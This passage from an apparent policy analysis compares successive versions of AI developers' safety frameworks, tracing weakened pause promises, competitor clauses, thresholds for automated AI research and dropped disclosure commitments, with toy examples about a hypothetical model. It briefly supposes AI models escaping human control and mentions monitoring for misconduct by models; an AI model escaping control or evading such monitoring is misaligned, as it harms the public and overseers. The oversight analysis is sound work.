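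Removing the lower level loosened the framework. The dates don't show that Anthropic removed it because a model was about to reach it, since the company also needed to replace a level it could no longer assess with confidence. By then, Anthropic had promised sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage. But version 3.0 has no early level for automated research, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that adding one "may be sensible".

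In version 3.1, Anthropic set two tests for crossing the threshold. The first, which is still in force, is met if its models could replace its entire research staff. The second is met if AI progresses at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible and substantial cause.

On its policy page, Anthropic describes this as a clearer definition that doesn't significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes". Part of the revision does clarify the definition, because readers of version 3.0 couldn't tell whether doubling referred to AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose capabilities, which is the harder test to meet because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency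 each grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives a gain of 81 times (9 × 9), not 18.

Version 3.1 tightened the threshold by adding a new way to cross it, replacing the research staff. The new baseline could tighten or weaken the threshold. Version 3.0 compared progress with a fixed period, while version 3.1 compares it with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Across the whole revision from 3.0 to 3.1, Zhu counted four weakenings and one addition.

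The changelog lists no change to this threshold in versions 3.2 or 3.3. In version 3.4, Anthropic added a condition. Progress must now be double the expected rate without AI, and also double the fastest rate that Anthropic observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. In symbols, let *r* be the actual rate of progress, *n* the expected rate without AI, *h* the 2018–2024 rate and *f* the fastest observed rate. The tests are then roughly:

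- Version 3.0: *r* ≥ 2*h*
- Version 3.1: *r* ≥ 2*n*
- Version 3.4: *r* ≥ 2*n* and *r* ≥ 2*f*

The next table applies them to four invented cases, in which *h* and *f* are both 1 and the other conditions hold.

| Expected rate without AI (*n*) | Actual rate (*r*) | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
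| 0.5 | 1.0 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

Version 3.4 is looser than version 3.1 because it adds a condition, which can only make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic also made another condition harder to meet by requiring that the trend seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where version 3.1 required only that it "could". The doubling test is no easier to meet than the one in version 3.0, provided that the fastest observed rate was at least as high as the 2018–2024 average. Only a model that could replace the whole research staff might cross the new threshold without crossing the one in version 3.0.

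Anthropic explained the July change with a case like the third in the table, where progress would have halved without AI and AI keeps it steady. It argued that such a trend may well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The argument holds as long as something else keeps slowing progress. In this example, AI already accounts for half of all progress. If the obstacle were temporary, such as a chip shortage, the pace could jump as soon as it ended, and the model would remain below the threshold until then.

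## Loosened pause promises and competitor clauses

A developer can also keep a threshold but change what it promises to do once a model crosses it. The strictest promise of this kind is a pause commitment, under which the developer stops training or holds back a release until the required safeguards are ready. Zhu identified 60 material changes, including additions, to the consequences of test results. Anthropic's pause commitment, the best documented case, began as a broad promise and is now a much narrower one that depends on its rivals.

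### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level required measures against theft and escape before the company trained a model at that level, and measures against misuse before it released one. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. "Scaling" covered better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the company couldn't avoid a pause by getting more out of the same computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

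Under version 1.0, missing tests could also stop training. Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model at ASL-3, so that it could recognise the next level of danger. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, saying that capability thresholds don't come in neat levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be a better way to organise the work, but Anthropic no longer has to finish the work before it trains a model.

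Version 2.0 weakened the main commitment. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve faster or simpler interim measures as long as they gave the same level of assurance.

Suppose Heron crosses its threshold in March and its classifiers won't be ready until June. Under a rule like the one in version 1.0, Heron's developer would have to wait until June to release it. Under the newer rule, the developer could offer Heron to a few hundred vetted customers in April if the two officials judged that vetting protected against misuse as well as the classifiers would. If they are right, those customers get Heron two months earlier with no loss of safety. But one of the two officials is the chief executive, who has commercial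 reasons to release Heron.

Version 2.2 still contained a definite promise to pause. If a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic hadn't yet met it, the company would not train other models at least as capable. It would compare each new model with the existing one during training, and if the new one became as capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until the standard was in place and sufficient. As a last resort, it would "delete model weights" that it couldn't secure. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to these rules in versions 2.1 or 2.2, so they probably date from version 2.0. They covered fewer cases than the original promise, which applied whenever Anthropic fell behind on its safety procedures, but they were more specific about when training had to stop.

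Anthropic also changed its approach to competitors. In a footnote to version 1.0, it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline it used to measure danger, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that catastrophic risk from other companies' models didn't make such risk from its own models acceptable. The later text that Stelling and colleagues scored, which predates version 3.0, took nearly the opposite position. It said that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and Anthropic might lower its own requirements. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

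In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the promises to pause training and delete weights. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from its recommendations to the industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The recommendations would have a developer make a strong argument for safety once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's own promises to delay are in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do:

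- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.
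- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises leave a gap. Suppose three competitors have highly capable models, two with excellent safeguards and one with almost none. Anthropic would have no commitment to delay, because it wouldn't be in the lead and not all its competitors would have strong safety measures. At most, it would have to try to adopt the two careful companies' better safeguards.

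The promise that applies when Anthropic leads also lasts only as long as the lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, needs a year to make its safety argument, and considers a lead of three months or less insignificant. If it pauses and its rivals keep working, the promise stops applying after six months, when the argument is only half finished. Six months of safety work would still be useful, but the old rule had no such time limit.

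The next table compares three versions in cases where a model needs stronger safeguards than Anthropic has in place. In the first three rows, the model is highly capable, and the missing safeguards protect against theft.

| Situation | Version 1.0 | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause or delay | Use interim measures, and pause training of models at least as capable | Delay while the lead lasts |
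| All rivals at this level have strong safeguards | Pause or delay | As above | Delay until Anthropic's are as good |
| One rival at this level has weak safeguards | Pause or delay | As above, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No promise to delay |
| The model crosses only the threshold for basic biological weapons | Pause or delay | Use interim measures, and pause training if protection against theft is missing | Anthropic must keep its ASL-3 protections, but makes no promise to delay |

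In the last row, "highly capable" refers only to the automated-research threshold. For biological weapons, Anthropic firmly promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. If those protections failed, Anthropic would break that promise, but the policy no longer requires it to stop training or deployment.

Version 3.4 keeps the three promises in the appendix. A passage Anthropic added in version 3.1 clarifies that the company can also pause in other cases, and in the current text it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. "Consider" is on the third rung of Zhu's ladder, so Anthropic could comply by thinking about a pause and deciding against it. The July change to the automated-research threshold has more effect, because a model that no longer crosses that threshold no longer triggers a promise to delay.

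### Meta's and OpenAI's dangerous models

Meta moved from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", according to its own changelog. The passages that Zhu quotes require Meta to define, implement and validate the safeguards before it releases a high-risk model. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, so showing that the model refuses dangerous questions asked directly is not enough.

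How much this weakens the framework depends on whether the old rule applied to the model with or without safeguards. Suppose that without safeguards Heron triples people's scores on the weapons test, and that with them it doesn't help at all. If the old rule applied to the model without safeguards, it prohibited the release, whereas the new rule allows the release given strong evidence. If the old rule applied to the model with safeguards, it already allowed the release, and the new text mainly adds a demand for evidence. That demand would be very hard to meet if Meta published the weights, because anyone with a copy could train the safeguards away.

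OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a pause commitment at the Critical level. In each of the three tracked categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it largely controls when a halt can end, although the framework separately requires the safeguards to be good enough during development. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Astra, its first Critical model, reached that level in September 2026, apparently before any update. This broke no promise, because "expect to" is only on the second rung of the ladder.

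### Three clauses about competitors

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would do less to reduce it. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on four conditions:

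- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only competitors that release such a system, but the framework itself also covers competitors that develop one without releasing it. The broader wording gives OpenAI more occasions to use the clause, but it would be difficult to confirm what safeguards a rival has on an unreleased model.

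Another part of OpenAI's framework takes competitors into account without requiring the four conditions to be met. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other companies protect their models. A rival's poor safeguards could therefore influence the group's judgement even if OpenAI never invoked section 4.3. Evidence that rivals use better safeguards could also lead the group to ask for more.

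Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, added a provision on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues say this provision lets Google justify deploying a model by comparing it with rivals' models. They found that Google weighs risk "holistically" and balances safety with innovation, without specifying a method. Zhu codes both this provision and section 4.3 as weakenings. OpenAI's clause is much more restrictive because it requires OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival it is responding to.

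Meta's framework depends on competitors in a less obvious way. Its threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If a rival has already released a model that can guide an attacker through making a weapon, a Meta model that can do the same arguably doesn't uniquely enable the attack, so it may never cross the threshold. Meta then doesn't need to invoke an exception or announce that it has lowered its safeguards.

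Anthropic's current policy combines the promises in its appendix with rules for marginal-risk arguments. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what the benefits of continuing are. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve it along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

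Anthropic's rules constrain who decides and what the company discloses, while OpenAI's mainly constrain the level of safeguards. Anthropic's appendix does not require the company to be safer than a careless rival, although the board or the trust could insist on that.

### How two clauses can weaken each other

Stelling and colleagues warn that when developers measure themselves against competitors, one company's lower standards lower the baseline for the others. They cite researchers who fear that developers will collectively weaken their standards. Whether this happens depends on the details of the clauses.

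Suppose Heron has a rival, Osprey, made by another developer. Each model lets through 100 of every 10,000 dangerous requests. Both developers have competitor clauses, and each loosens its safeguards as far as its clause allows. Let *k* be the number of dangerous requests a model may let through for each one its rival lets through. If the clause lets a developer add a "small" risk beyond its rival's, *k* might be 1.2. If the developer has to match its rival, *k* is 1, and if it has to be more protective, *k* is below 1.

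The developers take turns, starting with Heron's, and each takes one turn per round. The last three columns show how many dangerous requests Heron and Osprey let through.

| *k* for Heron | *k* for Osprey | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 120 and 144 | 249 and 299 | 516 and 619 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 and 120 | 117 and 140 | 136 and 163 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 100 and 120 | 100 and 120 | 100 and 120 |
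| 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |

In the first row, neither developer ever goes more than 20% beyond its rival, yet after five rounds Osprey lets through six times as many dangerous requests as at the start. The outcome depends on the product of the two *k* values. If it is above 1, each developer's loosening allows the other to loosen again, and the number of dangerous requests each lets through is multiplied by that product every round. Here the product is 1.44, so the number grows by 44% per round. If the product is 1 or less, the process stops after at most one developer has loosened its safeguards once.

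The second row shows a weakness in a condition like OpenAI's. Heron's developer stays more protective than Osprey's throughout, but both models keep getting worse because Osprey's clause is loose and Heron's developer becomes less protective as Osprey's does. Section 4.3 doesn't specify how much more protective OpenAI has to be. In this example, a 10% margin is too small to stop the decline, but a 20% margin is enough. OpenAI's condition on overall risk might also stop it if the company adds up the effects of all its adjustments, since each one might look too small to matter on its own.

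Overestimating how much a rival lets through has the same effect as a looser clause. If both developers have a *k* of 0.9 but overestimate by 30%, each behaves as if its *k* were 1.17, and loosening continues. OpenAI's requirements to confirm the rival's conduct and share supporting information are therefore important. But the information is hard to get, and Anthropic concedes in its appendix that it often won't know enough to tell which of its scenarios applies.

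Even a clause that stops the process can permit one large step. If Osprey starts at 300 and both developers have a *k* of 0.9, Heron's developer can go from 100 to 270. Osprey's developer can't go higher in response, because its new limit would be 243 and Osprey is already above that. Requiring each developer to stay more protective than the other prevents a spiral, but a careful developer can still move most of the way to a careless one's level.

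The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because competitor clauses permit loosening but don't require it. Laws, customers and staff may discourage a developer from using its clause. Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards also encourages tightening, at least when those safeguards are affordable.

### The argument against pausing alone

The usual defense of competitor clauses is that pausing alone may just hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Stelling and colleagues cite a similar point from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

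The argument can be right even if the only goal is to prevent harm. Suppose Heron lets through 100 of every 10,000 dangerous requests, Osprey lets through 300, and each receives half of all such requests, so that on average 200 per 10,000 succeed. If Heron's developer withdraws it until better safeguards are ready and everyone moves to Osprey, the figure rises to 300. The pause would have to produce something valuable, such as much better safeguards or an agreement with Osprey's developer, to make up for the extra harm in the meantime.

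However, this is an argument for keeping Heron available with its current safeguards, not for weakening them from 100 to 270. So it supports Anthropic's refusal to promise a lone pause better than it supports lowering safeguards under section 4.3. OpenAI could reply that strict safeguards also drive customers to careless rivals, because they block harmless requests or raise prices. That may be true of some safeguards, but the company would have to show it for the ones it wanted to relax.

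The argument also holds only if a rival is less careful and close enough to take the lead. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in version 3.4. Its definition of marginal-risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example of mutual loosening, much of Osprey's risk arose in response to Heron's, so Heron's developer would be wrong to treat it as unavoidable.

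Finally, the argument works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so if Osprey helps anyone who asks, a second careless model may add little risk. But if Heron and Osprey each had an independent 5% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.75%, so Heron would add almost as much risk as it would if Osprey didn't exist. OpenAI's section 4.3 covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as biological weapons, although its condition on overall risk should make the clause much harder to use for self-improvement.

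## Dropped promises to notify governments, publish results and consult outsiders

A threshold constrains a developer only if someone can find out whether a model crossed it. Suppose Heron triples people's scores on the weapons test, crossing the threshold, and its developer releases it without the promised safeguards. If the developer has to publish the scores, any reader can spot the breach. If it only has to report them to a government agency, a few officials can. If it has to do neither, outsiders may never learn that it broke its promise.

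Developers have made four kinds of promise that help outsiders check on them: to notify a government, to publish results, to give outsiders access to models or evidence, and to name the people who decide. When a developer drops one of these, outsiders depend on its goodwill to learn whether it is keeping its other promises. Dropping one doesn't in itself make a model more dangerous, and the developer may keep doing what it no longer promises.

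### Notice to the US government

Anthropic added a promise to notify the US government after version 1.0 of its policy and dropped it in version 3.0. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, the early policy mentioned communicating with governments in only one case, Anthropic's response to a bad actor scaling dangerously fast. IAPS suggested that developers at least tell the relevant agencies when a risk reaches a set threshold, such as ASL-3.

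In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, then the default for all its models. Two footnotes added weaker statements. If Anthropic held a model back from public release, it would "likely" share the evaluation details with a US government entity instead of publishing them. It also planned to share its confidential list of worrying weapons capabilities with organisations such as the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models.

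Anthropic left all three statements out of version 3.0, and version 3.4 doesn't restore them. In the nearest replacement, Anthropic promises that once a model can help make novel chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for early detection. Anthropic wouldn't have to tell policymakers which of its models could help with an attack.

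Anthropic's compliance document may address some of the same issues. A statutory duty to report could replace the old promise in practice, but only for the events and agencies the law specifies.

By version 3.0, Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place, so officials would have learned little from the promised notice that another model needed them. That was a good reason to move the notice to a higher threshold, such as the one for automated research, but version 3.0 doesn't attach it to any threshold.

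### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has strengthened some of its promises to publish and weakened others. Version 2.0 added a public page with overviews of past reports and future plans. The table tracks the main promises from version 2.2 onwards.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly released models | Summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards at release | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate discussion of any significantly more capable model | Much the same, but reports can omit models released in the previous 30 days |
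| Models used only inside the company | Details "likely" to go to the US government instead of the public | A public discussion within 30 days if the model adds significant risk under any of the four thresholds | A public analysis within 30 days, but only for greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Breaches of the policy | Information released "periodically" | Public notice is optional | Public notice is optional |
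| Yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Promised | Kept | Kept |
| Outside testing of security | Planned in the policy | Moved to the compliance document | Not restored to the policy |

Risk Reports must contain more than the old summaries did, including an overall assessment of risk. In its announcement, Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Williams and Freund agree that the reports are valuable for transparency but point out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

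The reports can also arrive much later than the old summaries. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could take up to six months to report on a model it doesn't consider significantly more capable than earlier ones. Under version 3.4, it could take about seven months because of the 30-day allowance.

In practice, readers may not have to wait, because Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it publishes system cards, its detailed reports on individual models, with each new release. Version 2.2 required model cards for significant new models, but version 3.4 has no such general requirement.

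For models used only inside the company, the newer versions are firmer than version 2.2, in which Anthropic said only that it expected to inform the government. However, version 3.4 no longer requires a public analysis of an internal model whose only added danger is help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may have narrowed the rule because customers can't misuse a model it hasn't released, although someone could still steal the model.

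The promise about breaches weakened most clearly. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would "periodically release information on internal reports" of possible breaches. Since version 3.0, it "may provide public notice" if it confirms a report involving a material safety risk. The new wording covers fewer cases, and "may" is two rungs below the earlier verb on Zhu's ladder.

Suppose an employee reports that Anthropic skipped a required test, and an investigation confirms it. Under the old text, Anthropic should eventually have told the public something about the case, although "periodically" set no deadline. Under the new text, the board will hear about it in a quarterly update at the latest, but the public might not. Risk Reports have to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, which would cover a disabled classifier but not necessarily a skipped test. The yearly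 outside review might catch the problem, but Anthropic doesn't promise in either version to publish the review's findings. Anthropic could fairly object that some employees' reports are unfounded and that publishing details might expose the people who made them. It could address both concerns by publishing the number of confirmed breaches with a short description of each.

Anthropic also relies on its own staff to notice if the public version of a Risk Report hides too much. Version 3.0 gave the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 guarantees it to only 200 employees, because the company is growing and some of the material is highly sensitive. Other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted copy. This weakens the commitment, though staff still get more than under version 2.2, when most received only summaries. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic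 to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public report.

### Access for outsiders

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when the company released models, so that outsiders could help test them. Zhu first coded this promise as removed, then decided that a clause in the 2025 framework was a weakened version of it. That clause doesn't mention governments, and it commits OpenAI to work with third parties on independent evaluations only if OpenAI deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". OpenAI can therefore release a model without outside tests whenever it considers its own sufficient.

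OpenAI's 2023 framework also promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. The 2025 framework's section on outside participation omits these audits and provides for independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards and expert opinions, all at OpenAI's discretion. An independent evaluation measures the model again but does not check whether OpenAI reported its own measurements accurately, as an audit would have.

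OpenAI's 2023 promises were weaker than they appear. Its Safety Advisory Group could decide how often audits took place, and the framework set no minimum. In two worked examples, OpenAI assumed that an audit would take place only if "qualified and effective auditors can be found". The 2025 text partly spells out limits that already existed.

OpenAI has continued to work with outsiders, and in November 2026 it announced agreements with assessors who would work inside the company, though its 2025 framework doesn't require those agreements. The compliance document it published in May 2026 mentions the US government and the European Commission as sources of feedback on its risk assessments "where appropriate", but an agency can give feedback without having access to a model.

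OpenAI's 2025 framework is clearer about publishing results than the 2023 version. In it, OpenAI promises to release information about the testing and the reasons for going ahead with each major deployment. The 2023 framework described a regularly updated scorecard of risks, but didn't explicitly commit OpenAI to publishing the results for each model. When it announced the 2025 revision, OpenAI said it had already published findings for models such as GPT-4o and o1.

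xAI weakened a promise about who tests its safeguards. In February 2025, the company committed itself to external red-team testing of them. Zhu matched this commitment to a sentence in the August 2025 version that is weaker on who does the testing. Employees can test safeguards well, but they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built them, and their employer has a commercial interest in the result. One point in xAI's favour is that it had labelled the February document a draft, so readers had some warning that the text might change.

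Anthropic replaced a broad promise to consult outsiders with a narrower, more demanding one. In version 2.2 of its framework, the company said it "will solicit input from external experts" while developing and conducting its assessments. Under version 3.0, it will "usually" seek outside feedback on a Risk Report. It must get a full external review only if the report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for the public to properly assess its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that is dangerous only in biology therefore doesn't need a full review.

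When the review does take place, outsiders, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, see almost the whole report and publish their comments. Anthropic asks for these comments within 30 days, but it can send the report after its chief executive has approved it, so the outsiders may be commenting on a decision already made.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework later let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such a review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 made the automated-research threshold harder to cross, so a full review is less likely to be required.

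### Who makes the decision

Google DeepMind's framework once named three councils with a role in its decisions. Zhu records that a later version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". When the framework named the councils, a journalist or regulator could ask whether a particular one had met, who sat on it and what it had decided. Under the new wording, Google could give the same job to a single executive without amending the framework.

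Google may have had an innocent reason for removing the names, since large companies reorganise often and a framework that names defunct committees misleads its readers. The names also guaranteed little, because a council of company insiders isn't independent. But Google could have kept an up-to-date list on a separate page, so that readers still knew which bodies were responsible.

Most developers have few commitments of this kind to drop. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on whether they provide for a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, a position it has kept in every later version of its framework. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit.

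### The deletion of "AISI"

xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 listed organisations with which the topics for its biological-weapons filter "were identified". By 22 August, xAI had replaced the file under the same version label and deleted "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the list.

Zhu judged the change not material, and the codebook supports that judgment. The sentence describes a past event and contains no commitment, and nothing else in the text changed, so xAI's obligations stayed the same. The deletion may also have corrected a mistake. If no institute had helped, the first text wrongly linked the filter to government, and xAI was right to remove the name. The quick replacement fits a correction better than a change of policy, though it doesn't prove that xAI was correcting a mistake.

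Deleting AISI's name is arguably material because outsiders can't inspect the filter. The government institute's involvement was one of the few reasons they had to trust the choice of topics, and they knew from the name whom to ask. The verdict also depends on verb tense, which xAI may not have chosen with care. If xAI had used the present tense ("we identify these topics with AISI"), the deletion would have counted as a weakening under the codebook.

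Zhu's verdict is better for counting commitments, because xAI had not promised to consult the institute again. But readers lost a piece of evidence, and a study of what developers disclose would have good reason to record that loss.

### The number of changes

Zhu traced twelve pairs of versions and found about 480 material changes, of which 20 concerned third-party involvement and 47 concerned disclosure. These counts include tightenings and additions, so they aren't totals of dropped promises. They also exclude Anthropic's revisions after version 3.0, which gave the trust new powers over outside review and narrowed the circulation of unredacted reports. Changes to named decision-makers fall under a separate governance category, which has 86 material changes but also covers many other internal procedures.

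Third-party involvement was the smallest of Zhu's nine categories, perhaps because the original frameworks promised little of it.

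## Documented tightenings

When developers announce that they have strengthened a framework, they may mean that they made an existing commitment stricter, added a new one, or now do more than the framework requires. For example, if staff at Heron's developer start monitoring every training run but the framework stays the same, only the developer's practice has become stricter.

The difference matters most if the developer changes its mind, because it can stop monitoring the training runs just by telling its staff, but it has to rewrite a public document to drop a test that the framework promises. Anyone who compares the versions can then see the deletion.

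A revision may also tighten one commitment while loosening another. Whether the tightening makes up for the loosening depends on what the developer must now do in the cases that the loosened commitment originally covered.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, is the best example of a developer tightening commitments it already had. Of the 39 commitments that Zhu traced from version 3.0, Google tightened ten, weakened six and left 23 materially unchanged. It also added eleven new ones. Tightenings outnumbered weakenings in only two of the other revisions that Zhu traced, one by Meta and a small one by xAI.

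| Revision | Tightened | Weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 13 | 11 | 57 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 4 | 56 | 26 |

Zhu compares each version with the one before it, so some of Google's tightenings may reverse earlier weakenings. If a developer halves the frequency of a test in September and restores it in April, Zhu counts one weakening and one tightening, although the test is as frequent as it was originally. Google weakened 17 commitments in version 3.0, seven months before version 3.1. Zhu's paper reports totals for the April revision, and the coding sheet released with the paper lists the individual commitments. To find out whether Google restored a particular promise, such as updating safety cases after release, a reader has to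 compare version 3.1 with both 2.0 and 3.0.

The two revisions also suggest that Google's tightenings aren't permanent. Google's September and April changes went mostly in opposite directions, and it can reverse the April changes by the same process.

Version 3.0 made one important addition, a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed a similar risk, persuasion, from its own framework. Google's threshold is hard to apply because the company would have to decide what counts as a "substantial" change in people's beliefs.

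The new manipulation threshold doesn't offset the changes Google also made in version 3.0 to its threshold for automated AI research, because the two cover different dangers. The looser rules in that version may even make the new threshold less useful, because Google now says only that it "may" update safety cases after release. Evidence from after release is especially important for manipulation, since its effects can build up slowly. A developer can also remove a whole category in one revision, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

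Meta added far more commitments than Google. Zhu traced 49 commitments from Meta's old framework and found 57 new ones in the April 2026 version, a third of all the additions in the study. The count should be read with some caution because it includes even sentences with "may". It also depends on how finely the coder divides the text, as Zhu acknowledges. A promise to test for five dangers might count once if Meta wrote it as one sentence and five times if Meta split it into five sentences.

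Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule in the same revision, and new commitments on other subjects don't restore it. Any new commitments about how Meta tests its safeguards are more relevant, because the decision to release a high-risk model now depends on those tests.

### Anthropic's reports, reviews and roadmap

The main additions in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy were Risk Reports, outside review of some of them, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic developed Risk Reports from a safeguards report it published in May 2025, which it found useful for both its own and the public's understanding. Besides describing the model, as a system card mostly does, a Risk Report must explain how the model's abilities could lead to harm, which protections guard against that harm, and how much risk remains overall.

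Anthropic also promises that the reports will address any gaps between its own protections and those it recommends for the whole industry. Suppose Heron's developer has adopted the same policy. If the industry recommendations call for security that can withstand a foreign intelligence service, and the developer can only stop ordinary criminals, it has to describe that gap in its report. Under the older kind of policy, such a gap could stop training.

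Anthropic hopes that publicising these gaps will raise public awareness and lead to better policy. This can only work if someone else, such as a legislator or a large customer, acts on the reports. The reports therefore don't make up for the loss of the pause commitment in cases where it would have required Anthropic to pause. However, they also provide information about models well below any threshold, on which the old commitment had no effect.

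Anthropic must get a full outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who know AI safety research well and have an incentive to be candid. It can avoid a mandatory review by redacting less, which also helps readers. When Anthropic introduced the requirement in February 2026, none of its models was capable enough to trigger it, but the company was running trial reviews in the meantime.

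The policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap, though not to meet the goals in it. The goals cover security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and public policy. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Another is to propose a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk increases.

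Anthropic has promised to grade its progress toward its goals openly, and its announcement mentions no further consequence for missing one. Suppose Heron's developer sets a goal of cutting its training computers off from the internet by June, but doesn't finish until September. If this is a roadmap goal, the developer can keep training and report that the work is late, whereas a binding rule might require it to stop training for three months.

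Anthropic argues that ambitious public goals can push it to act, as it believes the old policy did. Its best example is the set of classifiers it developed to block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. But Anthropic built those classifiers to comply with a requirement, so they are weak evidence that a goal without consequences would work as well. The goal of finding jailbreaks, which Anthropic declared met in October, is better evidence, though it is only one case.

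A goal is also easier to withdraw than a commitment. Anthropic removed the jailbreak goal from its roadmap without amending its policy, and it could remove an unmet goal the same way. Readers would probably notice, because Anthropic lists roadmap updates on a public page, but they couldn't say that it had weakened its policy.

Anthropic would have to amend the policy to drop Risk Reports, but it can still narrow them quickly. Version 3.1, released little more than a month later, made five material changes, and two of them concerned Risk Reports. One changed how the company uses internal feedback on the reports, and the other changed which internal models the reports must cover.

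### OpenAI's stricter practice in 2026

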